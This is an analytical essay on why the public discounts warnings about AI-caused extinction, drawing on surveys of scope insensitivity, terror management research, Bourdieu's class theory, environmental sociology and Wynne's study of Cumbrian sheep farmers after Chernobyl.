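People who work on existential risk usually think extinction is bad for a further reason, which the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated with a thought experiment. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted it to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most people rank these in that order, from best to worst, so the interesting question is whether losing the first 80% is worse than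 losing the last 20%.

With eight billion people alive, the first 80% are 6.4 billion people and the last 20% are 1.6 billion. But losing the last 20% also means losing everyone who would have lived later. Suppose that *N* people would live in the future and that each counts for a fraction *w* of a person alive today. Then losing the last 20% is worse if

1.6 billion + *wN* > 6.4 billion,

which means that *wN* must exceed 4.8 billion. Bostrom's conservative estimate of *N* is 10¹⁶. On that figure, losing the last 20% is worse for anyone who gives a future person more than about one two-millionth of the weight of a living one. For someone who gives future people no weight, losing the first 80% is four times as bad.

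Schubert and colleagues put the question to 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students, randomly assigning each to one version. In one version the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another it made people sterile without killing anyone. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future, but not from extinction. In the last, they read that humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. They found them through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and through related social media groups.

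The table shows the share who thought losing the last 20% was worse, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and total loss worst.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
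| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In both samples of the general public, every increase over the unprompted version was statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future, and that more of them might consider extinction uniquely bad if they thought about it carefully. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to say extinction was uniquely bad.

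This interpretation is plausible, but a reminder can also hint at the answer the researchers want. The version with the happy future changes the stakes as well as drawing attention to them, so people who answered it differently were not necessarily correcting a mistake. The results also don't demonstrate numbness, because a person who counted every death accurately but cared only about people alive today would give the same answer as the unprompted majority.

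The last column may help explain why warnings about extinction can sound like a philosophical game. Only 28 people in that group answered the unprompted question, but 24 of them thought extinction was uniquely bad. An advocate who talks about trillions of lost future lives starts from a premise that most listeners do not adopt unless someone points it out. But this cannot be why they dismiss AI risk altogether, because someone who thinks that killing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as killing everybody has ample reason to fear both.

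*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) provides better evidence of insensitivity to scale. In January 2023, the researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among the half who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, the median for extinction was 9.5%.

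So the comparison with a city halved the threshold, but humanity is about 8,000 times as large as the city. If only expected deaths mattered, the threshold for humanity should be the threshold for the city divided by 8,000. Since no probability exceeds 100%, that gives at most

100% ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125%.

The median answer after the prompt was 760 times higher. Some of this gap may reflect a reasonable reluctance to set priorities by multiplying small probabilities by enormous numbers, since not every theory of rational choice recommends doing so. Even so, people's answers clearly did not track the number of lives at stake.

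### Competition from other worries

The psychologist Elke Weber has used the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can only worry so much, so a new concern pushes out an old one. A parent with a sick child and an overdue electricity bill would have little worry left for AI. This would explain why many people tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction but few treat it as a priority.

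When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median respondent wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on this. But when another group of Americans ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

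But any ranking of eight issues must put something sixth, even if people have unlimited worry. The ranking shows that people care more about other things, which could just as well reflect a considered judgement as a shortage of emotional energy. To test Weber's idea, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether their concern about AI fell when, say, their rent rose.

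Coleman and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind such judgements. The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction this century, close to the 6% median in a survey of 80 specialists, and 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. The low priority people gave extinction therefore did not come from thinking it impossible or beyond anyone's control. Yet lowering people's threshold with the example of the city had no detectable effect on how they prioritised extinction against other issues.

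A lesson of 10 to 15 minutes in expected value, which taught people to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size, did not change their priorities either. It did lower their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%. The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. That may be too strong, because the control groups in the two experiments differed by more than a point on a seven-point scale, with one leaning towards preventing extinction and the other towards present problems. Still, the lesson's failure to change priorities undermines the idea that people would prioritise preventing extinction if someone explained the reasoning to them.

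### Death, exponential growth and personal experience

These mechanisms apply to many dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why warnings about human extinction from AI in particular have not mobilised the public. The paper names three barriers: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI.

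The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the fear of dying by clinging to their existing beliefs and sense of worth. If the theory is right, a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might get people's attention and then provoke them to reject it. A well-known 1994 experiment seemed to support the theory. Americans who had imagined their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one than Americans who had imagined watching television.

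*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes an attempt to repeat this result in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. Some laboratories followed a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers and others designed their own, but neither group found the effect. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, gives the overall estimate as 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

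Critics, including one of the original researchers, objected that the project's plan required at least 40 people in each condition. When they dropped the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues then analysed the data under 45 combinations of inclusion rules, and most of the analyses favoured no effect. Klein and colleagues themselves allow that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. They collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, and one of the original researchers had said they personally would not run the study at such a time.

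One failed replication does not refute a theory. *Registered Replication Report*, covering 22 laboratories and 3,447 people, confirmed that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, a review of more than 600 studies, concluded that some effects were probably real, though many could be spurious. It advised future researchers to expect a correlation of only about 0.18.

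Even a robust effect would not support Trippenbach and colleagues' theory, because preferring a patriotic essayist is very different from rejecting a warning. The theory also does not easily explain how people respond to other deadly subjects. Most Americans readily tell pollsters that they worry about nuclear weapons ending the human race, though extinction is as strong a reminder of death as any. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves point to the intense public interest in suicides linked to chatbots. If thoughts of death made people turn away, they should have avoided those stories too.

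They suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusually able to face reminders of death. Another explanation, based on the experiment by Schubert and colleagues, is that they attach far more importance to humanity's long-term future.

Studies have repeatedly found that people underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that starts at one and doubles every year passes a thousand in ten years, but someone who sees it go from one to two and expects it to keep adding one will predict eleven. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes the public find it unrealistic that AI could rapidly improve itself, as it does in the scenario *AI 2027*. The bias could well contribute to disbelief, but they cite no experiment in which correcting it made anyone take AI risk more seriously. Critics who understand exponential growth also doubt that AI progress will stay exponential. Most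 Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so people can be uneasy about its speed without being able to calculate it.

The lack of personal reference points is a better explanation, though the self-reference effect behind it originally concerned only memory. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this to political engagement. They observe that most people know AI takeover only from films such as *The Terminator*, which help them imagine it but also make it seem fictional. This may be why decades of vivid films have not had the effect we would expect from availability alone.

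They also consider a counterexample, the television film *The Day After*, which moved the American public in 1983 by depicting a nuclear war that had never happened. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, people can take an unprecedented catastrophe seriously when it resembles something that has already happened. In their message test, extinction was the weakest theme, while jobs and children did best.

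### Why the same danger moves some people and not others

Availability and the lack of personal reference points are the best-supported reasons why AI catastrophe might feel unreal, and the events of 2026 fit them. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues could point to three years of warnings without mass mobilisation and to very few internet searches for "AI extinction". The break-ins of summer 2026 and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic then gave people real events to remember. Slovic's dimensions help to explain why so many people told pollsters afterwards that they were afraid. There is too little evidence for psychological distance or the avoidance of death to treat either as a major explanation.

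None of these mechanisms explains why people who consider extinction bad, fairly likely and preventable still rank it below homelessness. Perhaps they see nothing they could do about it themselves. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how far various actors could reduce the risk of extinction. Governments averaged 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0. Ben Newell, the psychologist who wrote UNSW's article on climate change, argues that campaigns should spend less effort making the danger feel close and more convincing people that they can act and that their actions will work. Polls that ask people to rank their priorities may not distinguish those who feel powerless over AI from those who find the subject silly.

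A tendency everyone shares also cannot explain, on its own, why people differ. Liberals and conservatives in the United States lived through the same break-ins and warnings, but only liberals became much more worried about extinction. People's circumstances, their loyalties and whom they believe probably also affect whether a vivid event frightens them.

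## The view that class shapes which dangers seem real

Class might help determine whether a warning sounds urgent or idle. A lecturer who hears that AI could wipe out humanity may find it an absorbing problem, while the woman who cleans his office may see it as something for lecturers to discuss. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave the fullest account of why this might happen. He wrote about art, food and opinion polls, not disasters, so applying his ideas to AI goes beyond what he claimed.

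### Distance from necessity

In *Distinction*, Bourdieu (1984) tried to explain why people's taste in art depends so much on their education and family background. In one survey, he asked French people which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. Working-class respondents tended to choose sunsets, a little girl with a cat or a first communion. Secondary teachers claimed to see beauty in almost any object, and some people in newer white-collar jobs liked the idea of photographing a rope or cabbages.

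Bourdieu argued that people learn to admire a photograph of cabbages for its shapes, without thinking of food, only where they are free from urgent needs. They have this freedom in homes with enough money and at school, where they spend years on exercises with no practical result. He called this freedom "distance from necessity" and wrote that economic power is above all "a power to keep economic necessity at arm's length". The freedom produces a habit of mind that includes setting aside ordinary reactions, such as "horror at the horrible", to concentrate on form.

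Derek Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everybody requires something very similar, though Bourdieu never discussed it. To conclude that extinction is uniquely bad, a person has to set aside her horror at billions of deaths and focus on the structure of the comparison. On Bourdieu's account, people with a long academic training should do this more readily. The experiment by Schubert and colleagues loosely fits that prediction, since Oxford students reached this conclusion unprompted more often than the British public did. But the difference disappeared once the researchers described a very long and happy future, so the public could evidently follow the reasoning when given the premise.

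Bourdieu also thought that this kind of detachment always implies a claim to superiority over people who still have to worry about bills. If so, a cleaner may hear "this matters more than your rent" as a put-down, even if the speaker didn't mean it as one.

### The scholastic disposition

In a later book, *Pascalian Meditations*, Bourdieu applied the argument to scholars, including himself. The word "school" comes from the Greek *skholè*, meaning leisure, and the scholastic disposition is the tendency to treat a question as an exercise because nothing urgent needs attention. Bourdieu borrowed an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who described people listing every possible sense of a word instead of using the one that fits the situation. Bourdieu compared this attitude to children's games of "let's pretend" and thought it made scientific hypotheses and thought experiments possible.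 People who adopt it raise problems "for the pleasure of solving them" and can, in a phrase he took from Plato, "play seriously".

Bourdieu was troubled that scholars forget the conditions that allow them to think this way. An assumption that everyone in a field shares is harder to detect than a researcher's political or religious prejudices, which colleagues with other prejudices will point out. A Times Higher Education review of the book describes the resulting error as treating a particular case as universal and forgetting the social conditions behind it. People who spend their days discussing what a superintelligent machine would want could make this error by assuming that any sensible person must find the question gripping.

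The danger may still be real even if it takes leisure to study it. Bourdieu considered leisure a condition of every scholarly field, so epidemiology and climate science depend on it just as much as speculation about superintelligence does. If free time discredited a warning, it would also discredit nearly everything learned through research.

Some of the people who warn about AI don't fit this description well, because they mean their warnings literally. In *Distinction*, Bourdieu observed that people occasionally bring "inappropriate stakes" into intellectual games and treat an argument as a matter of life and death. He gave Rousseau as an example, and said that those who know how to keep their distance see such people as eccentrics or boors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, seems closer to this type than to someone playing a game. By extension, a cleaner could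 dismiss a warning as an intellectual game, while a professor could find the same warning ill-mannered because it is meant literally.

### The taste for necessity

Bourdieu argued that people who live under constraint come to prefer what the constraint allows. They choose clothes that are practical and good value, and dismiss the rest as fancy nonsense. He described a worker who sees a watch on sale for two million old francs and envies the money rather than the watch, because he cannot imagine a life in which a watch would be the best use for it.

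Bourdieu had evidence that the preferences outlast the shortage of money, which suggests they are not simply good budgeting. In the early 1970s, French foremen's households earned about a third more than skilled workers' households but spent almost the same share of their income on food, 35% compared with 38%. They spent nearly as much money on food as senior executives did, but much of the extra money went on foods such as cured meats, wine and butter, and little on the fish and citrus fruit that executives favoured.

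Neighbours and workmates help to keep such tastes in place. Bourdieu quoted the rebuke "Who does she think she is?" and argued that working-class people rarely talked about exhibitions and plays because mentioning them sounded pretentious. Talk of superintelligence might have sounded pretentious too at a warehouse lunch table in 2015. A worker who had read about it could have kept quiet, and so could a colleague, each assuming that nobody else cared. That is speculation, and it is less plausible for 2026, when warnings about AI spread widely on social media and many of those workers may have a chatbot on their phones.

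### Who feels entitled to an opinion

Bourdieu's most relevant evidence is in a chapter called "Culture and Politics", which examines people who don't answer survey questions. He collected results from French polling institutes between 1960 and 1976 and found that less educated people were less likely to answer, but how much less depended on the subject.

| Question | No answer, primary education | No answer, higher education | Difference |
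|---|---|---|---|
| How to bring up girls | 5.5% | 7.2% | −1.7 points |
| Whether teachers earn too little | 46.4% | 19.2% | 27.2 points |
| Whether the 1967 Middle East conflict had a connection with the Vietnam war | 40.6% | 8.5% | 32.1 points |
| Whether teachers lack proper training | 47.9% | 12.5% | 35.4 points |

Manual workers were not generally reluctant to answer pollsters. On a question about the government's role in industrial disputes, 13% of them gave no answer, compared with 18% of executives and professionals.

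One explanation is that less educated people knew less about foreign policy. Bourdieu accepted that knowledge mattered, but argued that people also need to feel entitled to an opinion, and that those who feel no such entitlement have little reason to learn. He supported this by comparing men and women with the same education. The women sorted political parties into almost as many categories as the men, which suggests they knew about as much. But they more often said they didn't know whether an issue was political, and more readily admitted not recognising a name, while the men tended to hide their ignorance. Bourdieu concluded that political indifference is "only a manifestation of impotence".

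That conclusion is too sweeping, as some of his own figures show. In 1968, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, 37% of French Communist supporters gave no answer when asked whether the Moscow agreements were satisfactory for the Czechs, a higher share than among supporters of any other party. The Communists presumably had views about Moscow but found them awkward to express.

Extinction by AI is a remote and technical subject for a survey question. If Bourdieu was right, many people without degrees will feel that it is a matter for scientists. A campaigner might easily mistake their reply, "That's not for me to say", for a dismissal of the danger. Most polls on AI cannot detect this attitude because their questions seldom offer "I don't know" as an option.

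Bourdieu also worried about people who do answer political questions, because they can reach the same answer in different ways. Some apply the moral sense they grew up with, others reason from explicit political principles, and others follow a party they trust. A pollster would record the same "very concerned" from a grandmother who thinks it wicked to endanger children, a socialist who opposes corporate power, and a loyal Democrat who has heard Chris Murphy speak. All three could give that answer without having considered whether a machine could escape human control.

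### How working men judged professionals

The sociologist Michèle Lamont found that workers had standards of their own, whereas in Bourdieu's account they mostly adapt to standards that other people set. Her book *The Dignity of Working Men* reports 150 interviews with working-class men in France and the United States. She later recalled in the online publication ProMarket that she conducted the interviews near Paris and New York in the early 1990s, with both blue-collar workers and white-collar workers in low-status jobs.

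Many of the professionals and managers Lamont had interviewed for an earlier book treated success as a sign of moral worth, but most workers separated the two. National Catholic Reporter's *Highfalutin class prejudice* quotes her describing how workers faulted the upper middle class for lacking integrity and respect for others and for having poor personal relationships. The workers based their own self-respect on being disciplined, responsible and caring. The French workers were more cynical about upper-middle-class values, while the Americans were more drawn to the promise of moving up, though some also criticised the "people above".

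Lamont's findings suggest how experts who warn of danger might come across, though she wasn't asking about them. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement relied on the eminence of its signatories. A manager might take a list of famous professors and chief executives as good evidence. A machinist who doesn't associate success with character might want to know whether these people are honest and how they treat their staff, which he can't learn from the list.

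Lamont interviewed only men. In a comment on the Crooked Timber post *Welcome Michèle Lamont* (2009), she explained that she had chosen men for the earlier book because they defined workplace norms, and had then kept to men so that she could compare the two classes. Her results may therefore be of little use for understanding working-class women.

### Popular realism

French research on environmental problems comes closer to showing how people with little money respond to a large and distant danger. Comby and Malier (2021), in *Les classes populaires et l'enjeu écologique*, drew on 84 long interviews, 40 of them with people from the working class and the lower edge of the middle class. The interviewers asked about daily life and did not say at the start that the environment would come up. Comby and Malier also used fieldwork on two public housing estates near Paris, where volunteers and a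 local association were teaching tenants to save water and energy.

The researchers found an attitude they call popular realism, a preference for the concrete and the reasonable, with some suspicion of idealism. It resembles Bourdieu's taste for necessity but seems less resigned. Régine, a secretary, ran her dishwasher at night because electricity was cheaper then. Tenants said they had been turning off lights in empty rooms long before anyone came to teach them to. The tenants got angrier about rubbish in the stairwell than about deforestation, whereas better-off people more often thought of the environment as a global problem.

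Comby and Malier met nobody who was completely indifferent. Maurice, a teacher at a vocational school who had immigrated from Ivory Coast, burst out laughing when someone suggested that he take shorter showers. He said that the shower was how he relaxed after working all day, and that "it isn't the little man's shower that destroys nature." Yet he knew that the climate was changing, and he had friends whose villages had disappeared under the rising sea. He blamed big companies, wars and nuclear tests, and could not see what sorting his rubbish would do about any of them.

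Maurice accepted that the danger was real but laughed at the suggestion that it was up to him to prevent it. A campaigner who asks him to worry about superintelligence may get the same response for the same reason. Americans seem to reason similarly about extinction. Coleman and colleagues found that Americans thought governments could do far more about it than ordinary citizens could.

He is also a slightly unusual working-class example, since he has a degree in mechanical engineering and owns a house in the country. Comby and Malier count him as working-class partly because he grew up in a poor farming family, has heavy debts and had to move back to public housing when his wife's commute became unmanageable. Their comparison with 44 better-off interviewees supports the claim that popular realism is more typical of people with less money, but his case suggests that people with degrees can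 hold it too.

The working-class interviewees also differed from one another. Laurence, a school social worker, was alarmed by the destruction of forests and bought organic eggs although she had to count her money. Olivia, a printer who was better off, put convenience and pleasure first and flew wherever she liked. Comby and Malier attribute such differences to the kind of resources people have. Those whose standing depended more on culture than on money tended to adopt environmental ideals, while those with more money than education tended not to. This counts against the simple theory that people become interested in distant dangers once they can pay their bills.

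### Prosperity and ways of life

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed a similar theory in the 1970s, but argued that people give priority for the rest of their lives to whatever was scarce when they were young. Those who grew up with war or poverty value physical and economic security, while those who grew up safe and prosperous take security for granted and care more about freedom, self-expression and quality of life, which he called post-material concerns. He measured this by asking people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He classed people who chose order and prices as materialists, and those who chose a say in government and free speech as post-materialists.

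Inglehart and Bourdieu both allow that the effects of early experience can outlast a change in income, but they differ on what happens when a whole country gets richer. Inglehart expected post-material values to spread as generations that grew up secure replaced those that had not. Bourdieu would expect a class difference to survive, because privileged people define their tastes against everyone else's and would adopt new tastes as the old ones spread.

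Post-materialism explains an interest in AI catastrophe only if people see such a catastrophe as a question of ideals. But survival is a material concern, and a pensioner who wants more police on the street for her own safety has the same reason to want safe AI. The theory may explain why prosperous people were the first to have time for the subject, but not why others would reject it once they heard about it.

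The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky put less weight on money and more on the groups people belong to. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), they asked how people choose which dangers to attend to, since nobody can attend to them all. One of their examples, retold in a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, is a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for special concern.

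Douglas and Wildavsky argued that groups select dangers that help hold them together. A voluntary group of equals has no strong leader and can easily fall apart, so its members benefit from believing in a threat from a corrupt outside world. They thought "global, irreversible damage" served this purpose especially well. A hierarchical group is more afraid of disorder and changes to the social structure. They contrasted the older, more hierarchical Sierra Club with Friends of the Earth, an egalitarian campaign against pollution whose founder had left the Sierra Club after its members voted to keep the club as it was. Powerful institutions tend to reply that life is full of risks and that nobody should exaggerate any one of them.

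This description closely fits a small network of volunteers who believe powerful companies are about to destroy the world. But several of the people who warn about AI run those companies, and Douglas and Wildavsky's theory would predict that people at the centre of power are complacent. The reviewer also found the theory "ill-tested" and its evidence mostly anecdotal.

The reviewer's main objection was that some dangers are simply real. The Hima, a cattle-herding people in Uganda, believed that anyone who drank milk too soon after eating vegetables would harm the cows. Doing so does not generally make cows sick, but most industrial pollutants do make people ill. Even if belief in an AI catastrophe helps keep a group together, the danger may be real, as it is with those pollutants.

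Kirkus Reviews notes that Douglas and Wildavsky also attributed the growth of environmental groups partly to the rising number of affluent, college-educated Americans, so they gave money some role. But they treated culture as separate from class. Under their theory, a rich and a poor member of the same close-knit church should fear much the same things.

### Whether the theory travels

Bourdieu feared that readers would find *Distinction* "very French". He conceded that the Parisian upper bourgeoisie was uniquely arrogant in its cultural judgements, but maintained that his model applied to every society with social classes. In *The choice of the necessary*, Deeming (2014) tested part of this model against a survey of attitudes in Britain and found clear class differences in preferences about food, clothes, the home and social life. These findings support the taste for necessity as a theory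 of what people buy and how they live, but they don't show that class affects which dangers people believe in.

Work has also changed since Bourdieu's surveys, in which manual workers had little schooling and professionals had secure careers. AI now threatens the jobs of some highly educated people, so a translator with two degrees may be under more material pressure than a plumber. If distance from necessity makes AI look like an intellectual puzzle, losing some of that distance might make the translator take the technology's other dangers more seriously too.

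Many readers also find the theory condescending, because saying that workers have no time for abstract questions can easily lead to saying that they cannot understand them. Bourdieu did not make the second claim. He thought that society wasted the political talent of people it excluded. He also scorned intellectuals who romanticised the working class, calling populism an "inverted ethnocentrism". Comby and Malier tried to avoid judging tenants by activists' criteria, but also refused to praise them as unwitting environmentalists when the tenants said they were saving money.

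A harder problem is that the theory treats a worker's conclusions as products of his class. If a bricklayer reads several articles about AI risk and decides that the argument is weak, Bourdieu's account encourages us to attribute this to his taste for the practical, although a professor who reached the same conclusion would expect us to address her reasons. If the bricklayer decides that the argument is strong, we can use the theory to say that he is deferring to educated people, so we learn little about him from it in either case.

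Material pressure could also make people take danger more seriously. Comby and Malier point out that poorer people in France suffer more from pollution while causing less of it. If someone used AI to shut down a city's water supply, a family with savings and a car could leave, while a family without them might have to stay. Money would not protect anyone from extinction, but it would help in many smaller catastrophes. People with less protection have good reason to fear those, and may find it easier to believe that a system they depend on could fail. A review in The New York Review of Books gives the example of a liquefied gas plant on an island in the Thames. A British government report put the chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand per year, and the reviewer doubted that anyone needed sociology to explain why people were scared.

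### What class predicts that psychology does not

If people ignore AI catastrophe only because it is hard to picture, making the question more abstract should put off a surgeon and a cleaner about equally. Bourdieu's theory predicts that it will put off the cleaner more. Researchers could measure this by comparing the difference between classes on an abstract question with the difference on a concrete one. Using Bourdieu's figures on teachers' training and girls' upbringing, the calculation is

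(47.9 − 12.5) − (5.5 − 7.2) = 37.1 percentage points.

If the effect of abstraction were purely psychological, the result would be near zero. But differences in knowledge could also produce a large result, so a good test on AI would compare people who know equally little about it. Researchers could also tell a random half of them that the survey particularly needed the views of people without technical training. If feeling entitled to an opinion matters, this should reduce "don't know" answers most among the less educated.

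The theory does not firmly predict how worried people in each class will say they are. Someone can fear AI and still feel that it is not for her to discuss, so equal worry among rich and poor would refute only a crude version of the class view. But education should matter more than income, because Bourdieu held that schooling trains people to treat remote questions as worth their time, and the foremen's shopping suggests that a pay rise does not quickly change a person's tastes.

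Bourdieu noticed that people often define their tastes against those of the groups closest to them, with whom they compete most directly. If the same is true of opinions about AI risk, the most scornful dismissals of it as an elite game should come from academics, journalists and programmers who move in much the same circles as the people giving the warning. Relatively few should come from people in more distant social groups, such as cleaners.

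## The view that people distrust those who give the warning

Most people cannot check whether an AI system could escape human control, so they have to decide whom to believe. According to the trust view, they look first at what a speaker stands to gain and how reliable she has been, and may never consider her argument. Unlike Bourdieu's theory, this view applies in every class. For example, a hospital consultant and a porter may both stop listening when they learn that the person warning them about AI also sells it.

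Distrusting the people who give a warning is often reasonable. A sensible person buying a used car, for example, discounts what the dealer says about the engine. The classic study of how people judge experts this way is about sheep farmers in the north of England.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

After the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the fells of Cumbria, the open uplands where farmers graze sheep. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne used long interviews with the farmers to reconstruct what happened next. Scientists and political leaders said at first that the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, but scientists expected the ban to last only about three weeks. The farmers could manage that,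 because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. It initially covered about 500 Cumbrian farms, and 150 of them were still under restrictions when Wynne published his study six years later.

The scientists had relied on a model based on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically, so they expected the lambs to take in one dose and then recover. But the fells have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile. Plants drew it up through their roots, sheep ate the plants, and the cycle repeated.

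This mistake became clear only over the next two years. Meanwhile, the scientists kept predicting that the levels would soon fall, and advised farmers to hold on to their lambs. Farmers could sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but the mark made the price collapse. Lowland farmers bought many of these lambs cheaply and resold them at a large profit once the caesium had gone. Some hill farmers followed the advice to wait, then found they had missed the deadline for compensation.

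The experts seldom consulted the farmers, who knew little about caesium but a great deal about sheep. Officials advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. One farmer said hill farms have so little valley grass that a full flock would have turned it into a desert within days and damaged the next year's lambs too. Another official expected caesium levels to drop once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, but a farmer told the interviewers, "I've never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw as fodder." Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite could bind the caesium. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

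The farmers also saw how uncertain the measurements were. One recalled a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test. The man with the counter tested them again and got the number down to three.

Older grievances did as much damage. Sellafield, a nuclear complex once called Windscale, stood close to the contaminated fells. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957 and spread radioactive material over much the same area, and the authorities had kept a good deal about the fire secret. Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield rather than Chernobyl. Scientists replied that they could tell the two sources apart because caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about ten to one in old material from Sellafield and about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl.

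When the interviewers asked farmers why they didn't accept this, many talked about the fire. That was their answer, though the researchers at first thought the farmers were avoiding the question. The farmers couldn't check an isotope ratio, but they remembered how the authorities had treated them in 1957. They had also asked the agriculture ministry for measurements taken on the fells before Chernobyl. The ministry sent figures from after the accident, and then figures from the coastal lowlands, so the farmers concluded that it either was hiding the data or had never collected any.

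The farmers turned out to be partly right. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. But the farmers' distrust was imprecise. Some accused the scientists of having known all along that the contamination would last, while others accused them of being too arrogant to admit their ignorance. As Wynne points out, these accusations contradict each other if taken literally.

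### The deficit model

The usual explanation for such disputes was that the public disagreed with experts because it did not understand the science. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. If it is right, experts should explain themselves more clearly and more often. Wynne saw this assumption behind a 1985 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He thought the report reflected scientists' anxiety that people could not or would not understand correct messages about risk.

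The scientists' claims in Cumbria were wrong, so clearer explanations would not have helped much. Wynne argued that the farmers were judging the experts by reasonable criteria: whether their predictions came true, whether they took account of what other people knew, whether they admitted mistakes, and whom they worked for. A farmer could apply all of these well without knowing much about radioactivity.

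Wynne thought trust depended in turn on people's social ties. Many of the farmers had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they refused to voice their suspicions to journalists. He warned that an attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows" although they had detailed views. Bourdieu had said that people also give this answer because they don't feel entitled to an opinion. A pollster who gets a "don't know" about AI can't tell which of these reasons applies, or whether the person simply doesn't know.

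Not everyone found this research convincing. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of a book apparently modelled on Wynne's study, called its results "hardly surprising": local people had great difficulty understanding science and were suspicious of experts. The reviewer has a point, since a person can be ill-informed and still be right to be suspicious. Wynne's interviews also covered only one close-knit farming community, so they cannot show how often distrust matters more than ignorance elsewhere.

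Distrust of the experts in Cumbria made people more afraid, because the experts had said there was little to fear. Distrust of researchers who warn about AI should have the opposite effect, because they say there is a great deal to fear. But AI companies also tell the public that their products are safe and useful, and anyone who distrusts those assurances has a reason to worry more. We therefore need to know which statements people distrust before we can use the trust view to predict that they will dismiss the danger.

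Most people also have no expertise in superintelligent machines comparable to the farmers' expertise, but they do have some experience of chatbots. Axios observes that when Americans hear that today's AI will transform their lives, many look at their own experience and wonder what the fuss is about. They are applying a version of the farmers' first test, which is whether what the experts say matches what happens. However, a chatbot's mistakes in 2026 are weak evidence of what a system built in 2030 could do.

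### Why reliance and distrust grow together

The distrust in Cumbria had a local history, but the sociologist Gil Eyal argues in *The Crisis of Expertise* (2019) that modern governments produce distrust of experts simply by depending on them. He begins with the British politician Michael Gove, who said during the 2016 Brexit campaign that people had "had enough of experts". The interviewer interrupted him, and the shortened version made the headlines. Gove was talking about experts "from organizations with acronyms" who claimed to know best and kept getting things wrong. He had in mind the economists who failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis.

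Eyal argues that our society relies on experts more than any before it, so expertise is not dying. He wants to explain why suspicion of experts has grown along with this reliance. His explanation is that the "scientization of politics" leads to the "politicization of science". Governments constantly make decisions that benefit some people and harm others. To make such a decision look fair, a government asks scientists to turn it into a technical question, for example by calculating an "acceptable" level of pollution. But that level still determines how much a factory must spend and how much pollution its neighbours must breathe, and neighbours who think they were treated unfairly begin to suspect the scientists as well as the politicians. The government responds with new committees, tests and agencies. These create more kinds of experts, who criticise one another in public and give people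 further reasons for doubt.

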